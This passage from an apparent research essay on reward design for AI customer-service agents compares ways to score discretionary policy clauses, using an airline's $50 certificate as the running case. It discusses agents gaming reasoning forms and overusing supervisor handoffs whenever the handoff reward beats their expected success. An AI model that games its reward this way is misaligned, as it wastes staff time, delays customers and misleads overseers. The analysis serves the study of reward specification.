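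The forms would have some value even if the agent gamed them, because a supervisor who reads "no evidence" beside a photograph of a hospital wristband can see where the agent went wrong.

### Rewriting the clause or asking a person

The company can also rewrite the open clause to leave less room for interpretation. He et al. automated this by having a model revise five principles until 12 readings of each led to nearly the same verdicts. Average disagreement about a principle on threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033, and disagreement about the other four also fell.

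The new wording sometimes required less. "Discourage and oppose torture" became "not promote or condone torture", which a response can satisfy by never mentioning the subject. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a checker would score some responses differently. He and colleagues added a reward for keeping edits small. This helps only partly, because changing "can" to "must" in the certificate clause takes just four character edits and turns a permission into a duty.

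Rewriting a clause makes sense when it sets a vague threshold, or when it covers a common case where Kaplow's analysis favours a rule. Rewriting a discretion clause removes the discretion the company wanted. If the company rewrites a clause, it should change both the written policy and the checker, so the agent's instructions match its reward. *DRIP-R*'s small test also favoured clarified text over a fixed outcome.

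The other option is to let the agent hand the case to a supervisor. This preserves the company's discretion and produces new precedents, but it takes staff time and makes the customer wait. It is also easy to overuse. Suppose a handoff earns h, and the agent expects to earn the full reward of 1 with probability p if it handles the case itself. The agent then earns more on average by handing over whenever h is greater than p. With h = 0.7, it will hand over every case in which its chance of success is below 70%, including difficult but ordinary ones. If h is 1 only for cases that depend on an open clause, the agent has to learn to recognise those cases, and the developer has to label them correctly.

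*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* shows the opposite risk. The agent's instructions tell it to hand over when a request needs authority it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when a dispute remains unresolved. The reward uses a simpler test, which scores a handoff 0 unless the customer's latest message contains words that suggest a request for an operator, or the case needs no documents and no attempt looked up customer data. An agent that checks the customer's records and then hands over an unresolved dispute can therefore follow its instructions and still score 0. Hardening the handoff clause in this way may explain some of the lost intent match, though the researchers didn't test that.

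### The designs applied to the $50 certificate

The table applies each design to the two customers from the earlier comparison of Programs A, B and C: the gold member, who qualifies for a certificate, and the regular member, who doesn't. It assumes that every judge reads the conversation correctly.

| Reward design | Gold member, sends $50 | Gold member, sends nothing | Regular member, sends $50 | Main weakness |
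|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the score | No score | No score | 0 | Only forbidden certificates get scores, so the agent may stop sending any |
| Accept a set of outcomes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Like customers can get different treatment |
| Model judge, asked only about the conditions | 1 | 1 | 0 | Over-literal verdicts, and trust in the agent's own claims |
| Match past staff decisions | High if staff sent one | High if staff sent none | Low, unless staff broke the policy | One person's choice becomes the key |
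| Judge with a canon for "may" | 1 | 1 | 0 | The choice of canon settles other ambiguities |
| Check the form of the reasoning | 1 if complete | 1 if complete | 0 if the form checks eligibility | Reasons can be empty |
| Rewrite as "must offer" | 1 | 0 | 0 | No discretion left |
| Hand over to a supervisor | Less than a handoff | Less than a handoff | 0 | Staff time, and needless handoffs |

The accepted set and the model judge give the same scores here but serve different purposes. The set lists the endings that comply, and the judge checks whether the customer asked for compensation to determine which set applies. With both in place, the judge only has to answer that narrow factual question, not whether the gesture was a good idea.

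If the gold member had kept the original booking, the designs would differ more. Withholding the score would be right until the airline explained its clause. The result under an accepted set would depend on which readings the developer allowed, and a judge's verdict would depend on the canon. A supervisor could decide the case, which would give the airline its first precedent.
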